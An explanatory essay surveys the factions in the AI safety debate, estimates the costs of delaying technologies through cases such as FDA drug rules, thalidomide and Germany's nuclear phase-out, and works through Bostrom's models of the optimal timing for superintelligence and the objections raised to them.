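On 26 September the American broadcaster NPR published *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions. It describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. Most of the participants differ on how large the risk is, whether slowing down would reduce it, and who should decide. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others.

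Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but thinks a slowdown would lower it only to 19.9%, because other countries would keep developing AI. Another puts the chance at 2% and thinks a slowdown would halve it. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the slowdown would save an expected eight million lives by the first person's estimates and 80 million by the second's, so the second person has ten times as strong a reason to slow down despite having a much lower p(doom).

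| Person | How large is the risk? | Would slowing reduce it? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods | Only a worldwide halt would | Governments, through a treaty |
| Dario Amodei | Serious, but very small if developers make the right choices | Yes, even a year or two would help | Companies with outside evaluators, then governments |
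| Sam Altman | Serious enough to adjust the pace | Yes, whenever safety falls behind capability | Each company, without waiting for others |
| Mark Zuckerberg | He expects a "very positive future" | Sometimes, for a particular company | Each company, guided by customers and liability |
| Jensen Huang | Products can be unsafe, but talk of extinction is unscientific | Only for a company that is out of control | Each company, without new laws |
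| Donald Trump | "Hoax" | No, and it would help China | Companies, under a voluntary accord |
| Guillaume Verdon | "Zero or near zero" chance of existential catastrophe | No, stagnation is more dangerous | Many competing developers |

eNCA lists Amodei and Yudkowsky together as doomers, but they disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants an international ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

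Altman has been placed in different camps without clearly changing his mind. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, some commentators cast him as the accelerationist in a fight with effective altruists, although he had called for government regulation of AI. eNCA now puts him in a cautious middle group. After supporting Amodei's call, Altman added the qualification that a company's safety promises should not depend on whether other companies behave responsibly, according to *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. His position is close to Amodei's on the risk but closer to Zuckerberg's on who should act. Musk called Amodei "right" and, a few days later, called Zuckerberg's statement "cool".

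Zuckerberg is hard to place. He opposes an industry-wide slowdown, yet he wants companies to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than to race towards recursive self-improvement. That race is the first of Amodei's two worries. If Meta and its competitors all did this, they would probably slow the kind of progress that alarms Amodei most, even without any agreement between them.

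Some people who like the accelerationist label also support pacing. On 22 September, the writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The subtitle adapts an old saying that hurried work causes mistakes that lose more time than care would have taken. In an invented example of how this could hold for AI, one developer's systems improve by 10% a month for a year. Another's improve by 15% a month for six months, but an accident then forces it to shut down for the other six. The first developer's systems end the year 3.1 times as good as they began, and the second's 2.3 times. The arithmetic favours caution only if hurrying makes a long stoppage likely. Someone who wants the fastest progress over a decade could accept the argument without giving any weight to extinction.

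Other critics reject assumptions that both camps share. The investor Michael Burry says that large language models are not AI and will never become generally intelligent, so there is nothing to slow. He also suspects that a slowdown would mainly serve the leading companies. Researchers in AI ethics focus on harms that people already suffer, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and disinformation. Truthdig suggests that on a map of these ideologies five feet wide, accelerationists and longtermists would be an inch apart, and AI ethics would be about three feet from both. Accelerationists and longtermists do agree on much about a vast technological future, but the comparison understates their disagreement about the chance of extinction, and that disagreement matters most to a government deciding whether to slow AI now.

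Some people who accept Amodei's diagnosis don't want him or his competitors to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse and calls the present race a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He opposes Amodei's proposal because he thinks it leaves too much to the companies, the opposite of Zuckerberg's objection that it takes too much away from them.

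On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which all signed an accord on AI safety. The one-page text calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Companies that had disagreed all month could sign because the accord let each set its own pace and mentioned future laws only vaguely. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Amodei called the accord "a start".

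In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier AI more generally. The law would apply to every frontier developer, including those whose leaders had said in September that each company should set its own pace.

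## Counting what a delay costs

The speed limits that Amodei wants in law would postpone some of AI's benefits, and so would the treaties that others drafted in 2025. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the loss:

net cost of a delay = yearly benefit × years of delay × share that depends on the technology − harms avoided

The share is the part of the benefit that people could not get another way. The harms avoided include only those that the delay itself prevents, weighted by their probability.

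Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and a regulator holds it back for two years of further tests. Older drugs would prevent 7,000 of those deaths anyway, so the new drug would save an additional 3,000 lives a year, a share of 0.3, and the delay leads to 6,000 more deaths. If there is a 10% chance that the tests reveal a side effect that would have killed 20,000 people, the tests save an expected 2,000 lives, which leaves a net loss of 4,000. If the chance is above 30%, the delay saves lives on balance.

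The calculation should use the yearly benefit once the technology is in full use. If doctors take up the drug gradually, so that it prevents 2,000 deaths in its first year and 2,000 more each year until it reaches 10,000 a year, a one-year delay leads to 2,000 additional deaths in each of five years, again a total of 10,000. The total would be lower if doctors adopted the drug faster after the delay.

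### Common errors

Many estimates count gross benefits, without subtracting the benefits of the substitutes that people would have used. In November 1981 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved timolol, a beta blocker (a drug that slows the heart), for preventing second heart attacks. The agency estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, calculated that the seven months between the publication of the decisive study and the approval had led to 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. He also gave a figure of 45,000 to 70,000, counting from 1974, when some evidence already existed. Both figures are gross because they leave out propranolol, a similar drug that had been on the American market since 1968. Doctors could legally have given it to these patients, although many avoided uses that the FDA had not approved.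 The higher figure also includes years in which researchers were still confirming timolol's effect.

Another error is to choose only technologies that turned out well. At a Senate hearing in 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman, a critic of American drug rules, was repeatedly pressed to name a valuable drug that the British had and Americans lacked. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, he mentioned practolol, a beta blocker that some patients with asthma or heart failure could tolerate better than propranolol. Practolol later proved to damage some patients' eyes and skin, and Gieringer lists about 1,000 casualties in Britain by 1975. In 1973 American patients seemed to be missing a useful drug, but a few years later the delay appeared to have spared them harm.

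Critics of caution also sometimes treat a postponed benefit as permanently lost. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year for 30 years, a two-year delay would lead to 2,000 deaths, not 30,000, because later patients would still receive it. Andreessen compared delay to murder, but he was describing an AI that was prevented from existing, whereas a pause would make it arrive later. The distinction matters less for a proposal with no end date, such as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, because nobody can say how long the delay would last.

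### The American drug rules of 1962

Economists have studied the losses from delay most closely in American medicine. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it unless the agency objected within sixty days. Amendments in 1962 also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over tests on people, and effectively removed the deadline. One company submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

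Meanwhile, the number of new chemical entities (drug compounds not sold before) that companies introduced in the United States fell from 233 in 1957 to 1961 to 76 in 1967 to 1971, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

Peltzman tried to measure how much patients had lost as a result. He fitted a model to data from 1948–1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the demand for medical care. He then used it to estimate how many would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to the new rules. To find out whether the rules had kept out useless drugs, he compared the demand for new drugs soon after their launch with the demand four years later. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand should have dropped as they learned how well the drugs worked. It hardly did, so he concluded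 that there had been few useless drugs to exclude.

As Seidman summarises the results, patients lost $300–400 million a year from the reduced flow of drugs and information and about $50 million from weaker competition. They gained about $100 million by wasting less on ineffective drugs. The net loss was therefore $250–350 million a year.

The main weakness is attributing the whole shortfall to the amendments. The decline began before they took effect and also happened abroad. Researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries, and after the thalidomide disaster, companies and doctors had their own reasons to be careful. Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies worked with the same science and had the same fears, but they did not have to prove that a drug was effective until 1971. New drugs became scarcer in Britain too, which suggests that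 the American rules were not the only cause. However, many drugs sold in Britain came from American laboratories, so the American rules may have caused some of the British decline.

Peltzman's conclusion would hold even if the rules caused only half of the $300–400 million loss, because the net cost would still be $100–150 million a year. The benefits would exceed the costs only if the rules caused less than about a sixth of the loss. His use of sales to measure value is harder to correct. Gieringer points out that worthless and even harmful patent medicines once sold extremely well, so what people pay for a drug can be a poor guide to what it does for their health.

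More recent evidence supports Peltzman on some points. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. He also finds that many patients with no approved treatment turn to unsafe or ineffective remedies that the FDA does not control, a harm that calculations of this kind often omit.

Gieringer counted deaths rather than dollars. He estimated from mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts that drugs introduced after 1950 had lowered the yearly American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people by 1977. If they had all arrived a year later, 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died per decade. He compared this with the worst drug disasters of the 1960s, which involved thalidomide, a concentrated asthma inhaler and a Japanese diarrhoea medicine. Each might have killed or disabled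 as many as 10,000 people in the United States.

Even if the rules had prevented all three disasters in a single decade, they would have spared 30,000 people, slightly fewer than his lowest estimate of the deaths from a one-year delay. Other researchers had often estimated delays of two years or more, which would make the difference far larger. But his method assumes that delaying approval by a year postpones every later benefit by a year. Doctors made little use of blood-pressure drugs for more than a decade after the first approvals, until public campaigns encouraged treatment, so approving those drugs earlier might have saved fewer lives than he calculated.

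Officials also have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. The parents of a child injured by a drug can testify, but a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it.

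### When refusal was right

The 1962 amendments passed partly because an earlier delay had prevented harm. In 1960 the FDA assigned Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she refused to approve it, despite constant pressure from the company, because evidence of its safety was inadequate. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 children. Gieringer estimates that American approval might have added another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties.

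Thalidomide still harmed some babies in the United States, because the old rules let companies distribute unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, without having to say that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* estimates 17, including some whose mothers obtained the drug abroad.

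By the formula, the refusal of thalidomide sacrificed very little. Other sedatives offered most of the same benefit, and the refusal prevented enormous harm.

But the delay succeeded only because other countries had not waited. Thalidomide's effects did not appear in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, including those on the most commonly used laboratory species, so more laboratory tests might have led the FDA to approve it. The decisive evidence came from women who took the drug in countries where it was on sale. Gieringer argues that if every country had been as cautious, the United States might have had the disaster itself. A delay prevents harm only if people learn something from it or use the time to make the technology safer. Under a worldwide halt to AI training, no country would be trying out more powerful systems, so researchers would have to learn from existing ones.

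The thalidomide case also supports a permanent ban less well than a temporary refusal. In 1977 Seidman quoted an FDA lawyer who said that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Doctors now use it to treat multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, and complications of leprosy, and they monitor patients to ensure that they are not pregnant. These precautions sometimes fail. In Brazil some leprosy patients shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and more children were born with the same defects. Even so, restricting who may take thalidomide lets some patients benefit from it, which a permanent ban would have prevented.

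### Germany's nuclear exit

The cost of giving up an existing technology is easier to measure than the cost of delaying a new one. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the German government shut down nearly half of the country's nuclear reactors and set a date for closing the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, estimated how this affected electricity supply and health. According to Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, the team used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a model that predicted each power plant's hourly output from inputs including demand, fuel prices, renewable production and grid limits. The researchers then ran the model as if the reactors had stayed open and compared the outcomes with and without the phase-out.

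Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of Germany's lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at €3–8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels shortens lives. In early calculations, which ran to 2017, they attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to the phase-out. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later analysis, gives a total of 5,800 avoidable deaths, fewer than 1,100 a year would have produced by 2017 alone. The death toll is uncertain, but both estimates put it in the thousands.

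When the researchers allowed for the possibility that the exit had encouraged investment in wind and solar power, their early cost estimate fell from $12.2 billion a year to $10.4 billion. They valued the lower risk of accidents and the savings on nuclear waste at only about $0.2 billion a year.

The cost in the early estimate would be justified only if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident over 21 years. At the bottom of the later range, the required chance would still be about one in ten. By one estimate, all the world's reactors together have an even chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of them, so its chance over 21 years was roughly 0.4% to 1%, assuming its reactors were of average safety. The conclusion assumes that an accident would cost at most about $750 billion. A 1% chance would lead to a very different result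 for a technology that could kill everyone.

The exit remained popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant.

### Growth and abundance

Researchers in progress studies and writers in the abundance movement are concerned with the combined effect of many such delays. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed progress studies in a 2019 essay because they wanted researchers to study why some places and periods had made so much more progress than others.

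The abundance movement concentrates on policy. In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that rules that solved one generation's problems can cause shortages in the next. Environmental reviews, for example, were meant to stop destructive building, but opponents can now use them to delay clean energy and public transport. Unlike most free-market critics of regulation, Klein and Thompson want governments to build more themselves.

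Cowen makes the most direct case for growth based on concern for the far future. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he, like most longtermists, rejects discounting people's well-being merely because they live later. He concludes that societies should aim for the highest rate of growth they can sustain without violating human rights. His measure of growth includes leisure and the environment as well as income. A small difference in the growth rate has large effects over a century, as the table shows for someone who now earns $50,000 a year.

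| Growth over 100 years | Yearly income at the end |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | $362,000 |
| 2% a year, except for one year without growth | $355,000 |
| 1.9% a year | $328,000 |
| 1% a year | $135,000 |

Over a century, income grows 7.2-fold at 2% annual growth and 2.7-fold at 1%. The middle rows are more relevant to a proposed pause. Stopping all growth for one year leaves people 2% poorer a century later, while permanently lowering the growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point leaves them 9% poorer. On these figures, a short pause reduces future income much less than a modest rule that slows growth forever. Critics who compare a six-month pause in AI training to a century of growth at 1% mistakenly treat a postponed benefit as a permanent loss.

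Longtermists can reply that 2% growth cannot continue throughout the far future. After 10,000 years, it would multiply income by about 10⁸⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If growth must eventually level off, a slower economy reaches the same level later. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes 7.2 times richer in 100 years, while one growing at 1% takes 199 years. The extra century would be a severe loss to the people who lived through it, but small compared with a future of a million years, which extinction would end. Cowen also has a reason to avoid catastrophes because he emphasizes sustainable growth, although economists disagree about whether faster growth makes them more or less likely.

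He himself thinks AI development should go ahead. In March 2023 he argued on his blog that nobody can foresee the effects of such a large change, and that an American pause would help China.

Other writers who favour growth are less opposed to slowing AI. That same month, Klein wrote in The New York Times that people had to either adapt to AI faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow it down. Yet *Abundance* opens with a scene from 2050 in which AI has helped to shorten the working week. Yglesias, who has long campaigned for more housing, supports work on extinction risks. Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, regards safety as part of what progress should deliver. Each of these positions is consistent, since someone can believe that apartment blocks and power lines are safe enough to build quickly without believing the same of superintelligence.

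One of the movement's largest funders also pays for longtermist work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long supported research on the dangers of AI and engineered pandemics. In March 2025 it announced a fund of at least $120 million for abundance and growth, to which Collison contributed. The organisation said in Berger and Reid (2025), *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, that it had already spent almost $27 million on housing reform since 2015 and over $20 million on scientific and technological progress since 2021. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* presents the fund as a step towards serving many donors. The fund's possible targets include zoning, energy permits and clinical trials, so it can speed up work in many areas without speeding up the training of AI models.

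### What slower AI would cost

AI already brings some measurable benefits. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose AI assistant warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. However, their patients did not report a significantly better recovery.

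AI has also helped to design new drugs. The company Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and to design a drug that acts on that target. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so only larger trials can show how well the drug works.

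In basic research, Google's AI "co-scientist" took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had taken years to reach the same explanation, but their work included the experiments that confirmed it. Google also chose to publicise this example, so it is weak evidence of how often the system's suggestions are right.

These results help to estimate the value of future AI, but a slowdown would not undo them. Even the strict agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using existing systems. The formula should therefore count only what new models would achieve beyond what people could achieve with current ones. Most of the world's clinics could first gain a good deal from current models.

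Testing also limits how soon discoveries reach patients. Insilico went from a target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, finishing by early 2021, but the results of its 71-patient trial appeared four years later. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. Trials and authorisation took another eleven months, even though regulators and manufacturers moved exceptionally fast.

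A long testing period does not by itself reduce the harm from a delay. If every drug takes eight years to test, a drug that researchers discover a year late reaches patients a year late. The harm is smaller only if promising drugs are already waiting for a limited number of trials, because a pause in discovery then shortens the queue before it affects patients. Better AI could also raise the success rate of drugs in trials. Grabowski and colleagues estimated in the 1970s that fewer than one in ten compounds entering clinical trials became products, and the rate is still about one in ten. If AI doubled that rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

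The number of deaths caused by a delay depends heavily on the share of AI's benefits that it postpones. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would eventually prevent five million of those deaths annually, far fewer than Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases implies. Suppose also that a one-year slowdown would postpone only 30% of this benefit, because existing models would find some of the treatments and others would have to wait for trials anyway. The slowdown would then lead to 1.5 million deaths, not counting any harms it avoided. The figure would be 250,000 if the share were 5%, and 4.5 million if it were 90%. Nobody has measured the share, so any confident estimate of the deaths caused by slowing AI is suspect.

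The slowdown could still prevent more harm than it causes. It would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 1 in 5,300 to save, on average, as many of the eight billion people now alive as would die from the delay under the middle estimate. Bostrom's models make a similar comparison in years of life.

Governments could also recover part of the loss by expanding and simplifying clinical trials. If reforms brought new treatments to patients a year sooner, they would roughly offset a one-year slowdown in the discovery of those treatments and also help patients whose drugs were developed without AI. An accelerationist could answer that the same reforms would save even more lives without a slowdown. That is true unless the slowdown prevents enough harm to make up the difference.

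## Deciding whose lives count

The break-even figure of 1 in 5,300 includes only the deaths of people alive today. Anyone who also counts people who might live later would accept a far longer delay for the same reduction in risk. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that people who count all possible lives should put safety ahead of speed almost without limit. In 2026 he calculated that people who count only present lives should often want superintelligence soon, even at considerable risk.

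### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an argument that an accelerationist could have made. Stars are giving off unused energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each. If they lived for a century, every century of delay in settling the region would lose 10²³ potential lives, or over ten trillion a second. If the settlers were conscious minds running on computers, the loss could be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

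Bostrom's advice to anyone who wants as many good lives as possible is "Minimize existential risk!", even though these numbers seem to make speed more important than anything else. He reasons that a delay loses a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that a settled future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it from 99% to 100% is then worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. Raising the chance from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of almost 20 million years, because the delay shortens a future that was only half likely to happen. Since galaxies last for several billion years, Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

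The result depends on counting distant years as much as near ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the same percentage point would justify a delay of only one or two years. The argument also doesn't support delay for its own sake, since on Bostrom's figures a pause that left the risk unchanged would waste trillions of lives a second.

In the same paper, Bostrom considered people who hold a person-affecting view. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that part of the appeal of such views is that nobody who exists is worse off if we decline to create a happy person. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by about 40 years on average. Bostrom thought this harm was in roughly the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease.

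He added, however, that some people now alive might survive until technology could extend their lives enormously, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1%. They would benefit only if humanity avoided extinction and the technology arrived before they died of old age. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore stress speed and balance it against safety, while someone who counts all possible lives should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

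### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper came out in February 2026, and Marginal Revolution (2026) reproduced its abstract that month.

Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people a day will go on dying if nobody builds superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it. Waiting for a better surgeon could be sensible, but not for too long.

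His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

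(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability of failure. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%.

That figure depends more on the assumed 1,400 years than on AI. The table applies the same formula to smaller gains, and its last two rows are additional examples.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Risk below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
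| 60 years | 33% |
| 45 years | 11% |
| 42 years | 5% |

The lower rows apply to a person who expects AI to cure several major diseases but not ageing. Better lives raise the thresholds. If life after the launch were twice as good as life today, the threshold in the second row would rise to 67%. Longer life also matters a great deal in the economist Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction risk.

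### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the main reason for a pause, which is that developers might use the time to make AI safer. Bostrom therefore asks when a launch would give people now alive the most expected years of life. His formula for the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- t* is the best number of years to wait.
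- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

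Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 (0.025) and m₁ at 1/1,400 (about 0.0007). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. For an initial risk of 20%, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

The effect of waiting one year shows why. To enjoy a very long life, a person must live until the launch and then survive it.

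| Initial risk | Chance of a long life if launch is now | Chance if launch is in a year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 93.1% | None |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 8 months |
| 50% | 50.0% | 53.6% | 9 years 4 months |

A year of safety work lowers an initial risk of 5% by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of people die waiting. It lowers an initial risk of 50% by five points, which outweighs those deaths. In both cases where waiting helps, a government that followed this model would launch the system once its chance of killing everyone had fallen to about 19%.

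The best wait before launch is longest when safety progress is moderate. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best course is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is 3.9 years if the risk falls by 50% a year, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year.

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which keeps the mathematics simple but makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they would be. He chose 2.5% because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but in a world of eight billion it would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The real rate is lower at first because most people are young or middle-aged, and it would rise as they grew old. The formula should use the death rate around the time of the launch. At 0.9%, a rough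 figure for the death rate in about ten years among people alive today, the best wait for a 20% initial risk is nearly ten years instead of eight months. With a 5% initial risk, an immediate launch would still be best.

### Discounting, risk aversion and priority for the worst-off

Bostrom then changes several assumptions about what people value. The table gives the best waiting times when the risk falls by 10% a year.

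| Assumptions | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount later years of life at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and people are moderately averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounted at 3% a year, an average of 40 more years of life is worth about 18 years today, and an average of 1,400 is worth about 33. If the only choice is to launch now or never, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. When safety progress is slow, so that a 50% risk falls by just 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from nothing to 29 years. However, discounting can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life today, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

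Risk aversion lengthens the optimal delay before launching superintelligence. Few people would accept a coin toss that could either double their remaining life or end it immediately. Bostrom represents this by making each extra year worth less than the one before, and bases the rate of decline on health economists' studies of how people value longer lives. The effect is modest because those studies suggest only mild aversion. They did not test gambles with everyone's lives, which people might feel differently about.

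Prioritarianism, by contrast, favours an earlier launch because it gives more weight to benefits that go to people who are badly off. People who are old, ill or poor tend to have less to lose from a failed launch, and many cannot wait for a safer one. An 85-year-old, for example, probably can't wait a decade, though a healthy 20-year-old could do so at little personal risk.

Bostrom considers a view of fairness that would instead favour the young, on which a person who reaches about 70 has perhaps had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would make a long delay more attractive, but he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is evidence that very old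 people value ordinary amounts of extra life, but it is only weak evidence of how anyone would value a thousand years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the basic model, safety improves at the same rate throughout. Bostrom thinks it would probably improve fastest just after developers had built a system capable of superintelligence but before they put it into general use. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months and 25% a year for the following year, which cuts it by nearly half in total. Progress then slows as researchers run out of easier problems.

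Under these assumptions, waiting is worth more after the system exists than before. In one example, the system would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20%. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause is about four months. If developers can speed up, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the normal date. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then slow down before launching it.

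He also adds safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and learns about it from a series of imperfect tests. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk. A fixed six-month pause, like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, could not respond to evidence this way.

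The advice to hurry now and pause later is based on invented rates of safety progress and on the assumption that the danger begins when developers launch the system. If a system could escape or do serious damage during testing, the pause would begin too late. Competing companies would also have to be willing to hold back a finished and very valuable system, and they might find it easier to agree on limits before anyone had one.

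Bostrom acknowledges many of the paper's limits. He leaves out future generations, the interests of digital minds and various stranger possibilities. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and he lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections and Bostrom's answers

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, where it drew a long and often hostile discussion. Many critics accepted the calculations but objected to whose lives and which wishes the paper counted.

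#### People care about what happens after them

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, because they also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that concern for relatives can favor an earlier launch as well as a later one, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want to launch sooner to save their grandparents.

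This is a good answer about relatives who are already alive, but it does not address the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom said that wish belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. He had planned to include one, but wrote that it might never get done.

One commenter tested how much this omission matters. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months gives people an average of about 1,120 more years. If people gave up a tenth of this to make humanity's survival more likely, they would still have about 1,008 years and could wait 11 years to launch, when the risk would be about 6% instead of 19%. The same model gives a much longer wait for someone who counts everyone in a future lasting a billion years, as in *Astronomical Waste*.

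| Whose lives count | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8 months |
| People now alive, who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for humanity's future | 11 years |
| Everyone over the next billion years | About 160 years |

The last figure assumes that safety work keeps reducing the risk at the same rate and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Other dangers would shorten the wait, perhaps by a lot. The three rows use the same estimates of AI risk and safety progress, so the difference between eight months and 160 years comes entirely from the moral choice of whose lives to count.

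Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the person-affecting view was too implausible to guide public decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked humanity's existence for any slim chance of immortality. He also suggested that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive went on to live happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Both points can be true, since people may care much less about the future than about themselves and still be unwilling to let humanity end.

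A commenter who defended the focus on present people cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers limited that finding to people asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way", so it may not show what participants would think after considering the consequences.

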